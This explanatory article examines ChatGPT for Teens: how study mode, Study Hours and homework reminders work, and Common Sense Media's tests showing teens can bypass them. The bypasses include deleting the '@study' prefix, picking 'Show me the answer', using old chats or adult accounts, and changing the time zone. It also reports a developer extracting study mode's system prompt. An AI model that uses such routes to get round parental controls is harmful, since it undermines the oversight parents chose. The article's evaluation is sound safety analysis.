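# Bypassing study mode and parent-set Study Hours in ChatGPT for Teens

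## What ChatGPT for Teens is

ChatGPT for Teens is a set of protections and learning tools that OpenAI turns on for ChatGPT users aged 13 to 17. Its homework tools include study mode, which responds to schoolwork with hints and questions instead of a finished answer, and Study Hours, which lets parents schedule when study mode is the default for new chats. Teens can get past both with very little effort, according to tests in the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens*, which the nonprofit Common Sense Media published in October 2026. OpenAI does not dispute that teens can leave study mode during Study Hours, and told the news site Axios that it built the feature that way on purpose (Fried, 2026, *Not safe for kids*).

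The institute describes ChatGPT for Teens as a collection of settings, prompts, classifiers (programs that sort accounts or messages into categories) and interface features. It is not a separate app or model. On its help page *ChatGPT for Teens*, OpenAI calls it "the same capable ChatGPT" with extra tools and settings. The model a 15-year-old uses can therefore write a history essay as well as the one an adult uses, but the added settings and features can change how ChatGPT responds when a teenager asks for one.

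Many young people could make that request. In the institute's 2026 census, 67% of 9- to 17-year-olds had used an AI chatbot, and 40% of the whole age group mentioned ChatGPT, far more than mentioned any other consumer chatbot.

### Timeline

OpenAI put the teen product together over about a year, and the homework controls for parents came late.

- July 2025: OpenAI releases study mode.
- 29 September 2025: OpenAI launches parental controls. Parents can set Quiet Hours, when the teen cannot use ChatGPT at all, and can switch off features such as voice and image generation. None of the settings in the launch post, OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025), concerns homework.
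- 20 January 2026: OpenAI begins to roll out age prediction, its automatic estimate of whether a user is under 18.
- 13 July 2026: Parents can now make study mode the default for every new chat. OpenAI announced this in an update to the parental-controls post, whose Chinese-language edition is OpenAI's *隆重介紹家長控制* (2025).
- 18 August 2026: ChatGPT for Teens launches with OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). Study Hours and homework reminders are new. The rollout is global, on free and paid personal plans, with full availability in Australia expected on 8 September, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT for Teens With Built-In Safeguards and Learning Prompts* (2026).
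- 7 October 2026: Common Sense Media rates ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18.
- 11 October 2026: The Malaysian newspaper The Star runs an opinion column, The Star's *Why my conversations with 'ChatGPT for Teens' made me very worried* (2026). The columnist had tried the new mode and found that it still did a user's homework.

The August date is a little misleading because OpenAI turned the features on for teen accounts gradually. The institute found that some arrived more than four weeks after the announcement, and that OpenAI didn't tell parents when each one went live.

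Common Sense Media is a US nonprofit that rates media and technology for families. In May 2026 it launched the Youth AI Safety Institute to test the AI products that children use and publish the results. The institute's funders include the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic and Pinterest, and Common Sense Media (2026) states that the institute alone controls its standards and findings.

Common Sense Media has both advised and criticised OpenAI. It advised on the 2025 parental controls, and Robbie Torney, who now leads the institute's evaluations, called them "a good starting point" in OpenAI's own post. Less than a month later the group rated ChatGPT "High Risk". In January 2026 the two organisations backed the same ballot initiative on AI safety for minors, which Common Sense Media described as the strongest measure of its kind in the United States. The Associated Press disclosed the funding in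 its October story, *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (ABC News, 2026). OpenAI's money would, if anything, make the group more lenient, but Anthropic, a competitor, also funds it. The funding probably matters less for the homework findings than for others, since anyone with a teen account can repeat the steps.

### Who gets it

OpenAI puts an account in ChatGPT for Teens if the owner gives an age from 13 to 17, or if age prediction estimates that the owner is under 18. OpenAI does not check ages at sign-up, as Ortutay (2026) noted in the Associated Press report *Meet OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens, which doesn't talk about sex or suicide*. The institute's testers typed in an age for each account, and ChatGPT never asked them to prove it.

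OpenAI uses age prediction because people can enter the wrong age. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the signals the system uses: how long an account has existed, the times of day when someone uses it, usage patterns and the stated age. A later OpenAI help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics that a user talks about. The estimate can change over time, and it can move an account into the teen experience even if the owner gave an adult date of birth. An adult moved there by mistake can regain the adult experience by verifying their age through Persona, an outside company that checks a live selfie, a government ID or both. OpenAI then stops running age predictions on the account.

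The opposite mistake matters more for homework, because a 14-year-old who signs up as an adult and isn't detected gets ordinary ChatGPT without the teen homework reminders. To find out how easily this happens, the institute's testers opened several accounts with a stated age of 19 and acted like young adolescents, asking about locker combinations, summer camps and middle-school coursework during and after school hours. Over seven days they ran roughly 1,000 prompts in more than 160 new chats, and in some of those chats they said outright that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies, but none of the accounts moved into the teen experience.

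According to Fried, OpenAI responded that the system deliberately relies on several signals instead of taking a user's word, and that a prediction can take up to two weeks. The test ran for only one week, so it can't show that the accounts would have been treated as adult permanently. It does suggest that a teen who gives a false birth date can use ordinary ChatGPT for a week, and possibly much longer. OpenAI also said that users get some added protections while they wait, though weaker ones than in ChatGPT for Teens. It described these as content protections, which suggests they don't cover homework.

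### Linked accounts and what a parent controls

A linked account is a teen's account connected to a parent's. Either person can send the invitation, by email or phone number, and the other has to accept. A parent can link to several teens, but a teen can link to only one parent at a time. Linking does not let the parent read the teen's chats. These rules, and the settings below, come from OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*.

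| Setting | What it governs | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce sensitive content | Extra safeguards against graphic or age-inappropriate material | On |
| Improve the model for everyone | Whether OpenAI can use the teen's chats to improve its models | On |
| Reference saved memories | Whether ChatGPT personalises replies from stored details | On where available; may be off in some regions |
| Health | Use of the health feature and connected health data | On where available |
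| Codex network access | Whether code run by ChatGPT Work can reach online services | On |
| Cloud browser | Whether ChatGPT Work can visit public websites | On |
| Voice Mode | Spoken conversation | On |
| Image generation | Making and editing pictures | On |
| Study mode | Whether new chats start in study mode | Off |
| Study Hours | Times when eligible new chats start in study mode | Off |
| Quiet Hours | Times when the teen cannot use ChatGPT | Off |

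(ChatGPT Work is a part of the product that can run code and browse the web.)

The last three rows are the settings a parent would use to manage homework, and all three are off until someone turns them on. Study Hours have no effect until a parent or teen picks the hours. These defaults are easy to miss in the launch post, where OpenAI put the heading "Stronger protections, on by default" over its content safeguards, which do apply from the start.

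OpenAI tells parents that a teen cannot change the settings they manage while the accounts are linked. The two study settings determine only how a new chat begins, so this guarantee does not extend to the rest of the chat. Linking is voluntary, and either the parent or the teen can unlink the accounts at any time. If the teen unlinks them, the teen regains control of the settings and OpenAI notifies the parent. OpenAI does not list leaving study mode among the events it notifies parents about.

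Teens with no linked parent still get ChatGPT for Teens and can set Study Hours for themselves. Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told Ortutay that the idea was to make the chatbot safe "even if you don't use parental controls". That aim is sensible if few families link accounts, but OpenAI had not said how many do. Torney and Jenny Radesky, a pediatrician who advises the institute, raised this question, among others, in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, which the institute published on launch day. They argued, based on the record of social media, that parental controls fail most families because people do not understand or never adopt them.

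### What OpenAI promised about homework

OpenAI worded its description of the study tools carefully. It wrote in August that if a teen asks for a quick answer, ChatGPT for Teens "can guide them" towards the steps that lead there. Homework reminders "can recognize" when a teen seems to be shortcutting an assignment and "redirect" the teen to study mode. During Study Hours, study mode is "on by default". A default applies unless the user changes it, and OpenAI promised only a default for the study tools, not a setting that teens cannot change.

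Still, a parent could fairly have expected more. "Redirect" sounds as though the teen ends up in study mode. On its help page, OpenAI writes that reminders "may suggest" study mode, which better describes a prompt that a teen can decline. The launch post also quotes Racquel Gibson, a high school maths teacher in Miami, who praised the reminders because they can guide students and "not simply hand them an answer". OpenAI also said, according to Ortutay's report, that it designed the teen chatbot not to give easy answers. The institute complained that most parents would expect more protection from the announcement than its testers found, and on homework that complaint seems right, even though no sentence in the post is false. The August post also omits a warning OpenAI gave a year earlier, when it launched parental controls, that its guardrails were not foolproof and that a determined user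 could bypass them.

Some headlines made ChatGPT for Teens sound stricter than the articles below them did. Android Authority's headline for Keverenge (2026), *OpenAI built a version of ChatGPT*, ended with "that refuses to do your kid's homework", and the line below it described the product as locking down homework shortcuts. Keverenge writes that the reminder "can redirect students" and that whether the safeguards work is "another question". The headline of TechRadar's *Not every student has someone at home who can help* called refusal the chatbot's smartest new feature for teenagers. The article says the chatbot is only "supposed to" notice a homework request and steer the student elsewhere, and warns that guardrails matter only if they hold up against a determined teenager. Axios' *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), published the same day, kept close to the company's wording and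 said the teen version would "steer" users towards working through schoolwork.

Torney and Radesky wrote on launch day that they had not yet been able to test the product. They wanted to know how easily a teen could bypass the reminder within the same chat, and whether a stuck or frustrated student could get the answer in another mode or while logged out. They also noticed in one of OpenAI's promotional images that the study tools sometimes let the student choose between getting the answer and learning step by step, even though headlines that day used the word "refuses".

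By October, short descriptions of ChatGPT for Teens had turned critical. Geoffrey Fowler, a former technology columnist who is now the institute's head of public engagement, announced the test results in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026). He wrote in the subtitle that the new mode "does kids' homework for them". The institute's full assessment is more qualified. Its testers found that study mode usually tutored students who stayed in it and did not pick the option to see the answer.

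## How study mode and Study Hours work, by OpenAI's own account

Study mode is ordinary ChatGPT with extra written instructions about how to respond. OpenAI wrote them with teachers, scientists and experts in pedagogy, according to its *Introducing study mode* (2025). They are system instructions, which developers put before a user's messages, and the model processes both together.

OpenAI chose this method so it could quickly revise the instructions in response to student feedback. It accepted that the method would cause "some inconsistent behavior and mistakes across conversations", and planned to train study mode's behaviour into its main models later.

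OpenAI also built study mode "with college students in mind". Under the heading "Flexibility", it listed the ability to switch the mode on and off during a conversation as a key feature. That makes sense for a 20-year-old who opens study mode because she wants to study, but the same switch is available to a 14-year-old whose parent scheduled the mode and who may not want to study.

### What the instructions ask for

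On the day OpenAI released study mode, the software developer Simon Willison asked ChatGPT to print its study instructions. Several approaches produced the same text, so he concluded that it was probably genuine. In the extract published in *OpenAI: Introducing study mode* (Willison, 2025), ChatGPT was to ask about the student's goals and grade level, and to aim its explanations at a tenth-grader if the student didn't reply. It was then to use questions, hints and small steps, and to check that the student could restate each hard idea. The instructions included the line "DO NOT DO THE USER'S WORK FOR THEM", in capitals, and a ban on essay-length responses. OpenAI may have rewritten the text since July 2025, but its current description of study mode is still consistent with these instructions.

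If a student asks outright for the answer, ChatGPT is supposed to remind them that working it out is a better way to learn, according to Axios' *ChatGPT's new study mode won't give you the answers*. Common Sense Media, which had early access, gives an example in its *Parents' Ultimate Guide to ChatGPT Study Mode*. Its testers asked why Harper Lee has Calpurnia sleep on a cot in the kitchen in *To Kill a Mockingbird*. Regular ChatGPT explained at length. When the testers asked for one paragraph with a few typos, so that it would sound as if a ninth-grader had written it, ChatGPT wrote that too.

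Study mode first asked how much of the book the student had read, then asked about the Finch family and the town's racial rules. When the testers repeated the request for a paragraph with typos, ChatGPT declined, offered to write it with the student, and asked for a sentence or two to start from. This is a single exchange from a guide for parents, so it illustrates the intended behaviour but can't show how often ChatGPT follows it.

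On its current help page, *Using study mode in ChatGPT*, OpenAI warns that study mode "may sometimes provide a direct answer" and suggests that the student then ask for hints or a quiz. This is good advice for students who want hints, but it doesn't stop others from using the answer they've been given.

### Switching it on and off

Study mode works on every ChatGPT plan and with every model, on the web and in the iPhone and Android apps. On the web, a signed-in student types "@study" in the message box or searches the "+" menu, then selects Study. A web address also opens the mode directly. In the apps, Study is in the "+" menu. The student can then type a question or upload material such as class notes, a worksheet or a photo of a maths problem.

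The Study option is missing from three parts of ChatGPT:

- Temporary Chats, which stay out of the user's chat history. A user starts one by opening a new chat and selecting "Temporary", as OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* explains.
- GPTs, which are customised versions of ChatGPT that users and companies build for particular purposes.
- Projects, which are workspaces that keep related chats and files together.

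Turning study mode off takes one action. While the mode is on, a Study marker appears in the message box. OpenAI tells desktop users to place the cursor next to the marker and press Backspace or Delete. Some layouts show a small × to press instead, and in others selecting Study again in the menu may turn the mode off. OpenAI mentions no password, waiting period or confirmation.

### Homework reminders

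Homework reminders are for teens who are using ChatGPT without study mode and seem to be taking a shortcut on an assignment. OpenAI hasn't explained what counts as a shortcut, or how ChatGPT tells whether a requested essay is for school or for fun.

The reminder offers study mode, and the teen can decline it. In an example from OpenAI's launch post, ChatGPT asks how the teen wants to approach an algebra problem, then guides the teen through it in study mode. Neither the launch post nor the help page for the teen product describes ChatGPT withholding the answer from a teen who declines. Reminders also aren't listed among the parental controls, so parents have no documented way to make them stricter.

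### Study Hours and Quiet Hours

Study Hours put study mode on a schedule. A teen or a linked parent picks a start time, an end time and the days of the week, and "eligible new chats" start in study mode during those hours. A parent sets the schedule in Settings, under Parental controls. Neither the parent nor the teen can change it by asking ChatGPT, although ChatGPT will change some other parental settings when a parent asks.

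OpenAI never fully defines "eligible", but most of its meaning can be inferred from the exclusions. Study Hours apply to new conversations in what OpenAI calls "the main ChatGPT experience", but not to GPTs or Projects. Temporary Chats are presumably excluded too, since the Study option isn't available there, though OpenAI doesn't list them. OpenAI says Quiet Hours cover ChatGPT Work but doesn't say whether Study Hours do.

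Study Hours apply only to new chats, so they have no effect on a chat that is already open. If a teen starts an ordinary chat at 4:30 p.m. and Study Hours begin at 6, the teen can return to that chat at 7 and carry on as before. A teen could do this by accident.

Quiet Hours, which a parent can set in several blocks, are much simpler because they block the teen from using ChatGPT at all, whether to write an essay or to get an explanation of a quadratic equation.

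### Defaults and locks

Study Hours are easy to misread because the teen cannot change the parent's schedule while the accounts are linked, but study mode itself is only a default, which the teen can change once a chat is open.

| Control | What it does, by OpenAI's description | Default or lock? |
|---|---|---|
| Study mode, chosen by the student | Guides the student until the student turns it off | Neither; the student opts in |
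| Homework reminder | Suggests study mode | Neither; it is a suggestion |
| Parent's study mode setting | Starts new chats in study mode at any hour | Default |
| Study Hours | Starts eligible new chats in study mode at set times | Default |
| Quiet Hours | Blocks ChatGPT at set times | Lock, while the accounts are linked |
| Required study mode in ChatGPT Edu | Keeps regular chats in study mode | Lock, except in GPTs and Projects |

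The last row covers ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI's version for educational institutions. In some Edu workspaces, an administrator can require study mode. ChatGPT then applies it automatically and the Study selector disappears, so students have no marker to delete.

OpenAI could be clearer about how Study Hours differ from the Edu requirement. On the study mode help page, it advises anyone with a managed setting to "ask your parent or workspace admin to change it", which could lead a parent to think the two work the same way. OpenAI doesn't say there that a teen can delete the marker during Study Hours. But its instructions for turning study mode off make no exception for those hours, and Common Sense Media's testers confirmed that deleting the marker works.

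The Edu version also suggests that OpenAI chose the soft default for families and was not technically limited to it. When study mode came out in July 2025, neither parents nor administrators could enforce it. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Launches Study Mode in ChatGPT to Promote Active Learning* reported that Leah Belsky, OpenAI's vice president of education, acknowledged this and said the company might explore such controls, particularly for institutions. OpenAI later gave institutions a way to lock study mode, while parents got a default.

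A teen can end Quiet Hours by unlinking their account from their parent's. The Youth AI Safety Institute found that changing the device's time zone also gets around them.

### Changes to the help pages

OpenAI's description of the study controls did not change in substance between late October and the start of December 2026. OpenAI last updated the study mode page around 19 October, about twelve days after Common Sense Media published its rating. The text of *Using study mode in ChatGPT* was identical in late October and mid-November.

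The parental-controls page has changed more since the summer. In early August, OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT* listed a study mode setting with no schedule, and allowed only one block of Quiet Hours. By 28 October, the page included Study Hours and several blocks of Quiet Hours. Later edits expanded the section on safety notifications and, by 1 December, put the list of settings into a table. OpenAI still described Study Hours as controlling how new chats start.

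The institute had recommended two changes that would directly affect homework: removing the "Show me the answer" option whenever study mode is on, and enforcing the parent's schedule so that a teen can't get around it by deleting a prefix. OpenAI's help pages mention neither change.

OpenAI's pages also disagree on whether the older Study mode setting still exists. On the study mode page, OpenAI writes that Study Hours "replace the older Study mode setting", but its parental-controls page still lists that setting separately, as Engadget's *How to set up ChatGPT's parental controls to protect your teen* did in September. A parent who wants study mode on all day can turn on the older setting if it still exists, but would otherwise have to schedule Study Hours around the clock.

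### An essay request at 7 p.m.

Suppose a 15-year-old has a linked account and her father has set Study Hours from 6 to 9 p.m. on school nights. At 7 p.m. on a Tuesday, she asks ChatGPT to write a 600-word essay on the causes of the First World War. According to OpenAI's documentation, ChatGPT would handle her request as follows.

1. She decides where to ask. Her father's schedule applies to her teen account, so it doesn't follow her to another account or another company's chatbot. This choice is hers.
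2. She opens ChatGPT on her own account and picks a chat. If she returns to one from the afternoon, or uses a GPT or a Project, Study Hours don't apply. A Temporary Chat probably has the same effect, and it also stays out of her history. This choice is hers too.
3. She starts a regular new chat, and it opens in study mode. This is the one step that her father's setting decides.
4. Before she sends anything, she can delete the Study marker. The choice is hers, and OpenAI describes nothing that would stop her.
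5. If she leaves the marker in place and asks for the essay, ChatGPT should ask what she already knows about 1914 and help her plan an argument. The outcome now depends on how well the model follows its instructions, and OpenAI warns that it sometimes gives a direct answer. ChatGPT may also present a "Show me the answer" option, which would hand the choice back to her.
6. If she has deleted the marker, she is using ordinary ChatGPT. A homework reminder may appear and suggest study mode. She can accept or ignore it, and OpenAI doesn't describe any further barrier before the essay.
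7. Her father can't read the chat, and OpenAI lists no alert for leaving study mode, so he won't learn from ChatGPT which path she took.

She can therefore get the essay at almost every step, mostly by using ordinary features of the product. Setting Quiet Hours instead of Study Hours would stop her at step 2. An Edu workspace that requires study mode would remove step 4, but she could still get the essay through a GPT or a Project.

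### Should parents be able to lock study mode?

OpenAI's main argument for leaving the choice open is that teens should have a say in how they learn. The Youth AI Safety Institute reports that OpenAI defended the pop-up with the answer option as giving teens agency. Common Sense Media's own writing offers some support for this. Its 2025 guide told parents that study mode works best when students want to learn, and that a student who uses it is "making a conscious choice to prioritize learning". A teen forced into the mode makes no such choice, and might type "idk" until the questions stop.

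A lock would also get in the way of harmless requests. Study Hours apply to every eligible new chat during the set times, whatever its subject, including one about a pasta recipe or a French word. Some schoolwork also needs only a quick answer, as when a student who has finished ten algebra problems may just want to check the results. How annoying a lock would be depends on how well study mode handles such requests, and OpenAI hasn't published anything on that.

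Teens might also switch to another chatbot. Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, told Axios that without a safe space teens are "going to go to a less safe model experience". She was defending the existence of a teen product, but the same reasoning applies to the design of Study Hours. If ChatGPT refuses to write an essay at 7 p.m., a teen can easily open another chatbot, which may have weaker protections on subjects more serious than homework.

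TechRadar made a related point about access, using the example of a teenager who is stuck on an algebra problem at 10:30 at night and can't afford a tutor. This is a good argument against banning ChatGPT or setting Quiet Hours during homework time, but a weak one against locking study mode, because the locked mode would still help with the algebra.

The case for a lock starts with an objection Torney and Radesky raised at launch, that OpenAI's study tools sometimes leave the choice to "developing learners". Their objection is strongest when a teen is short of time, as in the institute's example of an assignment due in 15 minutes, because the shortcut is then most tempting and a default has the least influence. Fowler reports in *AI isn't just doing students' homework. It's doing their thinking* that 63% of teens who use AI for schoolwork told the institute's pollsters they use it to get answers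 instead of working them out.

Belsky gave OpenAI's view of learning at the 2025 press briefing, saying, "Learning requires friction." Picciano's *ChatGPT Launches New "Study Mode" Feature* quotes the remark from Education Week. Study mode adds that friction, but a user can remove it by pressing Backspace.

The current design lets a teen reverse a parent's decision to set Study Hours without the parent knowing. In one respect, this is worse than having no control, because the parent may stop checking homework, believing that ChatGPT is handling it. The institute raised this concern about false confidence for the teen product as a whole.

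The arguments for a soft default seem good enough to keep one for most teens, but they aren't reasons to deny a lock to parents who want one. OpenAI already lets parents turn off voice and image generation, and block ChatGPT completely during set Quiet Hours, so it doesn't treat a teen's autonomy as decisive elsewhere. Quiet Hours are also more likely to send teens to a rival than a study mode lock would be.

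An optional lock would have to cover old chats, GPTs, Projects and Temporary Chats, and a determined teen could still get around it by using another chatbot. A smaller change would be to keep the default and notify the parent when a teen leaves study mode during Study Hours. The teen would lose some privacy, but the parent would at least know when the schedule wasn't working.

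## Common Sense Media's tests before and after the launch

On launch day, Torney and Radesky published questions about getting around the study tools. Seven weeks later, the Youth AI Safety Institute had clear answers to two of them. A teen can get the finished assignment with almost no effort, either in the same chat or by switching from study mode to ordinary ChatGPT.

The institute reported no tests of logged-out sessions, the third case it had raised. This gap matters because a parent's schedule is tied to the teen's account and presumably has no effect when nobody is signed in. The institute also reported no homework tests in GPTs, Projects or Temporary Chats, where OpenAI doesn't offer study mode.

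Torney and Radesky had also asked how often ChatGPT for Teens gives answers that look great but are only partly right. They had found an example in OpenAI's publicity, an interactive picture of the ideal gas law. The law relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature, so that heating a sealed container raises the pressure inside. In OpenAI's version, moving one slider didn't show the effect on the other quantities. Torney and Radesky argued that students may find a subtle mistake like this harder to spot than a completely wrong answer. The October homework results don't answer the question, because the institute reported how often ChatGPT completed an assignment but not how often the work was correct.

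### How the institute tested homework

From 13 July to 17 August 2026, before the teen features existed, the institute's testers ran a full set of prompts on paid ChatGPT Plus accounts. Some accounts belonged to invented 13-year-olds with a linked parent, and others to invented 17-year-olds without one. From 25 August to 28 September, the testers repeated the prompts on accounts that they had confirmed were in the new teen mode, and added free accounts and other ages. They ran more than 4,000 prompts in total, about half of them before the launch.

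Homework was a small part of the testing. Before the launch, the testers gave 40 assignments to a 13-year-old's account and the same 40 to a 17-year-old's. They repeated this on new accounts of the same ages in late August and September. That makes at least 160 homework requests, or about 4% of the total. Tests with study mode on would add roughly 80 more if the testers used the same assignments. Much of the remaining testing concerned mental health and companionship.

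Although the tests covered 40 assignments, the institute describes only two pieces of schoolwork, an eighth-grade problem set on the Pythagorean theorem and a high-school history writing prompt. Testers attached the assignment file and asked ChatGPT to complete it. The institute doesn't explain how two pieces of work became 40, but testers probably repeated them. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* explains that testers often run the same prompt, or variants of it, several times because a chatbot's responses vary. The results may well hold for other schoolwork, such as a chemistry worksheet or a Spanish translation, but the institute doesn't report trying either.

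It also gives no rule for deciding that ChatGPT had "completed" an assignment. Its mental-health scoring was much more explicit, with psychiatrists deciding in advance which prompts called for a crisis resource and testers checking each response for particular kinds of help. For homework, a reader can't tell how testers would have scored a detailed essay outline, or a problem set with the last question left for the student. This matters little for the post-launch results, since ChatGPT completed everything, but the pre-launch figure of about 80% could shift if testers scored borderline responses differently. The institute didn't calculate how often different people gave the same response the same score (inter-rater agreement).

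The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Making AI safety evaluations smarter* explains that the institute's staff and child-safety experts hold conversations on real accounts set to a particular age. The alternative is to script a fictional teen through an API, which lets software send messages straight to a model. An API test would probably have missed the most important homework findings, because the answer pop-up and the "@study" prefix are features of ChatGPT's interface.

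Testers mostly kept the default settings, with memory on and no custom instructions. They used accounts based in the San Francisco Bay Area and did not test Voice mode, image generation or group chats.

### What ChatGPT did with the assignments

| Study setting | Test accounts | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study mode off | Ages 13 and 17 | Before launch | ChatGPT completed about 80% of assignments |
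| Study mode off | Ages 13 and 17 | After launch | Homework reminder appeared in 91% of runs; ChatGPT completed 80 of 80 |
| Study Hours on, "@study" left in place | Age 13, linked | After launch | Pop-up with "Show me the answer" appeared in 43% of responses |
| Student typed "@study" | Age 17, unlinked | After launch | Pop-up appeared in 90% of responses |
| Study Hours on, "@study" deleted | Linked teen account | After launch | ChatGPT completed 100% of assignments |

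The results with study mode off probably matter most for a typical teen, because study mode is off by default. With it off, a teen doesn't have to delete anything or pick a special option to get finished work. The testers asked for it, usually saw a reminder, and got it anyway.

ChatGPT was good at detecting these requests and showing the reminder, as OpenAI had promised. The reminder appeared in about 73 of 80 runs, assuming each of the 40 assignments was run once on each of the two accounts. However, the requests were about as obvious as possible. The institute doesn't report what happens when a student pastes in one question at a time, or how often the reminder interrupts a teen who is writing a story for fun.

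When a teen in study mode asks ChatGPT to do an assignment, ChatGPT often opens a pop-up asking how the teen wants to proceed, and one of the choices is "Show me the answer". The institute writes that the option "does what it says", although ChatGPT occasionally declined to provide a complete assignment after a tester selected it. The institute gives no figure for how often that happened, so the table shows only how often testers saw the option.

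The institute doesn't explain the large gap between 43% and 90%. The two accounts differed in age, in whether a parent had linked to them, and in how study mode came on, so any of these could be responsible. Age seems the least likely, because the institute detected no meaningful difference between the experiences of 13- and 17-year-olds in any of its tests. The gap could also exist because OpenAI was trying different versions of the product on different accounts. During one of the mental-health tests, ChatGPT asked a tester to compare two responses from "a new version of ChatGPT", so OpenAI was running at least some experiments on teen accounts at the time.

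Even at the lower rate of 43% per attempt, a teen who asked in three separate chats would see the pop-up at least once about 81% of the time if the attempts were independent. This is only a rough estimate, because ChatGPT might treat the same assignment the same way each time.

Deleting "@study" is more dependable. According to the Youth AI Safety Institute, Study Hours add that prefix to the start of each of the teen's messages, and deleting it once is enough for the whole chat. In the institute's tests, ChatGPT then completed every assignment. The institute doesn't say how many times it ran this test, but the result is consistent with OpenAI's own instructions for turning study mode off.

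Study mode typically tutored testers who stayed in it and didn't choose to see the answer. There may have been exceptions, but the institute doesn't report how often ChatGPT volunteered finished answers in study mode. It also doesn't describe a test in which a student stays in the mode and keeps insisting on an answer, so its results provide much more evidence about leaving study mode than about whether persistence works within it.

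The institute proposes making Study Hours follow the parent's schedule instead of the device's clock. This would stop teens from bypassing Study Hours by changing the time zone, but it wouldn't stop them from deleting "@study". To prevent that, OpenAI would have to keep study mode on for the whole session, or at least ignore the deletion during the scheduled hours.

### Teens with adult accounts

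All of these controls depend on OpenAI treating the account as a teen's, and it never did so for the testers' accounts with a stated age of 19. A teen with such an account can still choose study mode but doesn't have to bypass any teen controls to get a finished essay.

The Youth AI Safety Institute doesn't report how many assignments ChatGPT completed on the adult-registered accounts, although testers discussed middle-school coursework and homework on them. There is little reason to expect that it completed a smaller share there, since it was already completing about 80% of assignments for declared teens before the new features arrived.

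Even after a parent links accounts and sets Study Hours, the teen can do homework on another account with an adult birth date.

ChatGPT acknowledged the testers' claimed age without switching on the teen features, and the institute worried that parents would take these replies as evidence that the protections were active. The institute asked OpenAI to say which accounts age prediction covers, how quickly the protections should start, and how a family can check that they are on.

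The test can't show how common this problem is, because the institute didn't estimate how many teens register as adults. But even the week the test covered is long enough to finish several assignments.

### What the before-and-after comparison can show

The institute called the launch a "natural experiment", meaning an event outside the researchers' control that lets them compare similar cases with and without it. For homework, the only real comparison was with study mode off. ChatGPT completed about 80% of the assignments before the launch and all of them afterwards, even though OpenAI had just introduced a feature to discourage shortcuts.

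Something about ChatGPT's behaviour very probably changed, since luck is an unlikely explanation for the results. If ChatGPT had still had an 80% chance of completing each assignment, and the runs had been independent, the probability of 80 completions in a row would have been about one in 56 million. The runs weren't fully independent, because they seem to have come from two pieces of schoolwork on two accounts with memory on, so a change in how ChatGPT handled the history prompt alone could have changed many of the results at once.

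It is much harder to say what changed. The Youth AI Safety Institute acknowledges that OpenAI may have altered the underlying model between July and late September, and that its test design can't separate such a change from the effect of the teen settings. The testers also used new accounts after the launch. The numbers would be the same whether OpenAI now relies on the reminder to discourage shortcuts, so the model itself completes assignments more readily, or a general update made ChatGPT more likely to complete them for everyone.

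Testing adult accounts in both periods would have helped show whether the teen settings made ChatGPT more willing to do homework. If it had also become more willing for adults, the settings would be an unlikely cause. The institute had adult-registered accounts in the second period, but it reports neither a homework completion rate for them nor an earlier test of adult accounts. The evidence therefore shows only that the launch didn't make ChatGPT less willing to do homework in these tests, not that ChatGPT for Teens made it more willing.

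The main findings about bypasses don't depend on the before-and-after comparison. OpenAI introduced the pop-up and Study Hours with the teen product, so neither has an earlier version to compare. Testers could see whether the answer option appeared and whether deleting the prefix worked. The 80 completions also make frequent refusals unlikely for requests like the ones they used. Again assuming independent runs, the true refusal rate is plausibly no higher than about 4%, by a standard statistical rule of thumb.

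The tests don't measure how real teens respond to the controls. The testers were trying to get the assignments done, so they continued past the reminder every time. If the same reminder persuaded half of all teens to try study mode, the institute would still have recorded 80 completions out of 80. Its claim that homework reminders "rarely change the outcome" of a conversation goes further than its evidence, which shows only that the reminder doesn't stop a teen who wants to continue.

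OpenAI could answer this by publishing its data on how often teens accept the reminder, choose "Show me the answer" or delete the prefix during Study Hours. The institute complained that OpenAI had released no safety data for individual features and asked it to share its internal assessment results.

### The "High risk" score for effectiveness

The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) rated ChatGPT "High risk" on "Be Effective", one of its eight principles. The scale has five levels: Minimal, Low, Moderate, High and Unacceptable. ChatGPT was rated High on three other principles, Moderate on two and Unacceptable on two.

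"Be Effective" measures whether a product works as intended and brings a real benefit. Reviewers also ask whether a company's claims create unearned trust, and whether it markets the product for a purpose the product can't reliably serve. In explaining the score, the institute said that testers could bypass study mode in every configuration they tried, and that the homework and break reminders seldom affected what happened next. The score also covers more than homework, because the institute counted the harder reading level of ChatGPT's crisis responses.

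Whether the High rating is fair depends partly on whose intention counts. OpenAI intended teens to be able to leave study mode during Study Hours, so in that sense the feature works as designed. A parent who sets the schedule probably intends something stricter. The institute asks about unearned trust, so it seems to give weight to the parent's expectation, which seems reasonable for a parental control. Study mode itself performed better than the score implies, since it usually worked as a tutor for students who used it that way.

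The homework results probably couldn't have produced the overall "Unacceptable Risk" rating by themselves. The Youth AI Safety Institute rates each harm on a grid with five levels of likelihood and five of consequences. It described academic shortcutting as highly likely, with moderate consequences. The grid has no "Moderate" level for consequences, but a harm at the middle level, "Considerable", can't be rated above High however likely it is. The institute also stresses that its ratings involve judgement and aren't calculated mechanically. It based the overall rating mainly on missed crisis referrals and parent alerts that didn't arrive.

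Study Hours contributed a little to one of the two Unacceptable scores, the one for "Put People First", which covers whether adults stay meaningfully involved. The institute criticised the language around Study Hours and safety notifications for implying a stronger safety net than testers found.

### OpenAI's objection

OpenAI told several news organisations that the tests didn't accurately reflect how its teen safeguards work in practice. It said most of the testing "may have begun and concluded before activation of parental controls was complete", in which case the tests would not establish whether parental safety notifications work as designed. The full statement is in Marketplace's *ChatGPT for Teens' safeguards don't work, risk assessment finds* (2026), which accompanied a radio interview with Tom Siegel, the institute's executive director.

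OpenAI doesn't mention study mode, Study Hours or homework reminders in the statement. The closest it comes is a general remark that the testing doesn't reflect expert views on how AI can support teens. The version ABC News carried made the objection sound broader than it was, because it quoted OpenAI calling the findings "inaccurate" but left out the sentence about notifications.

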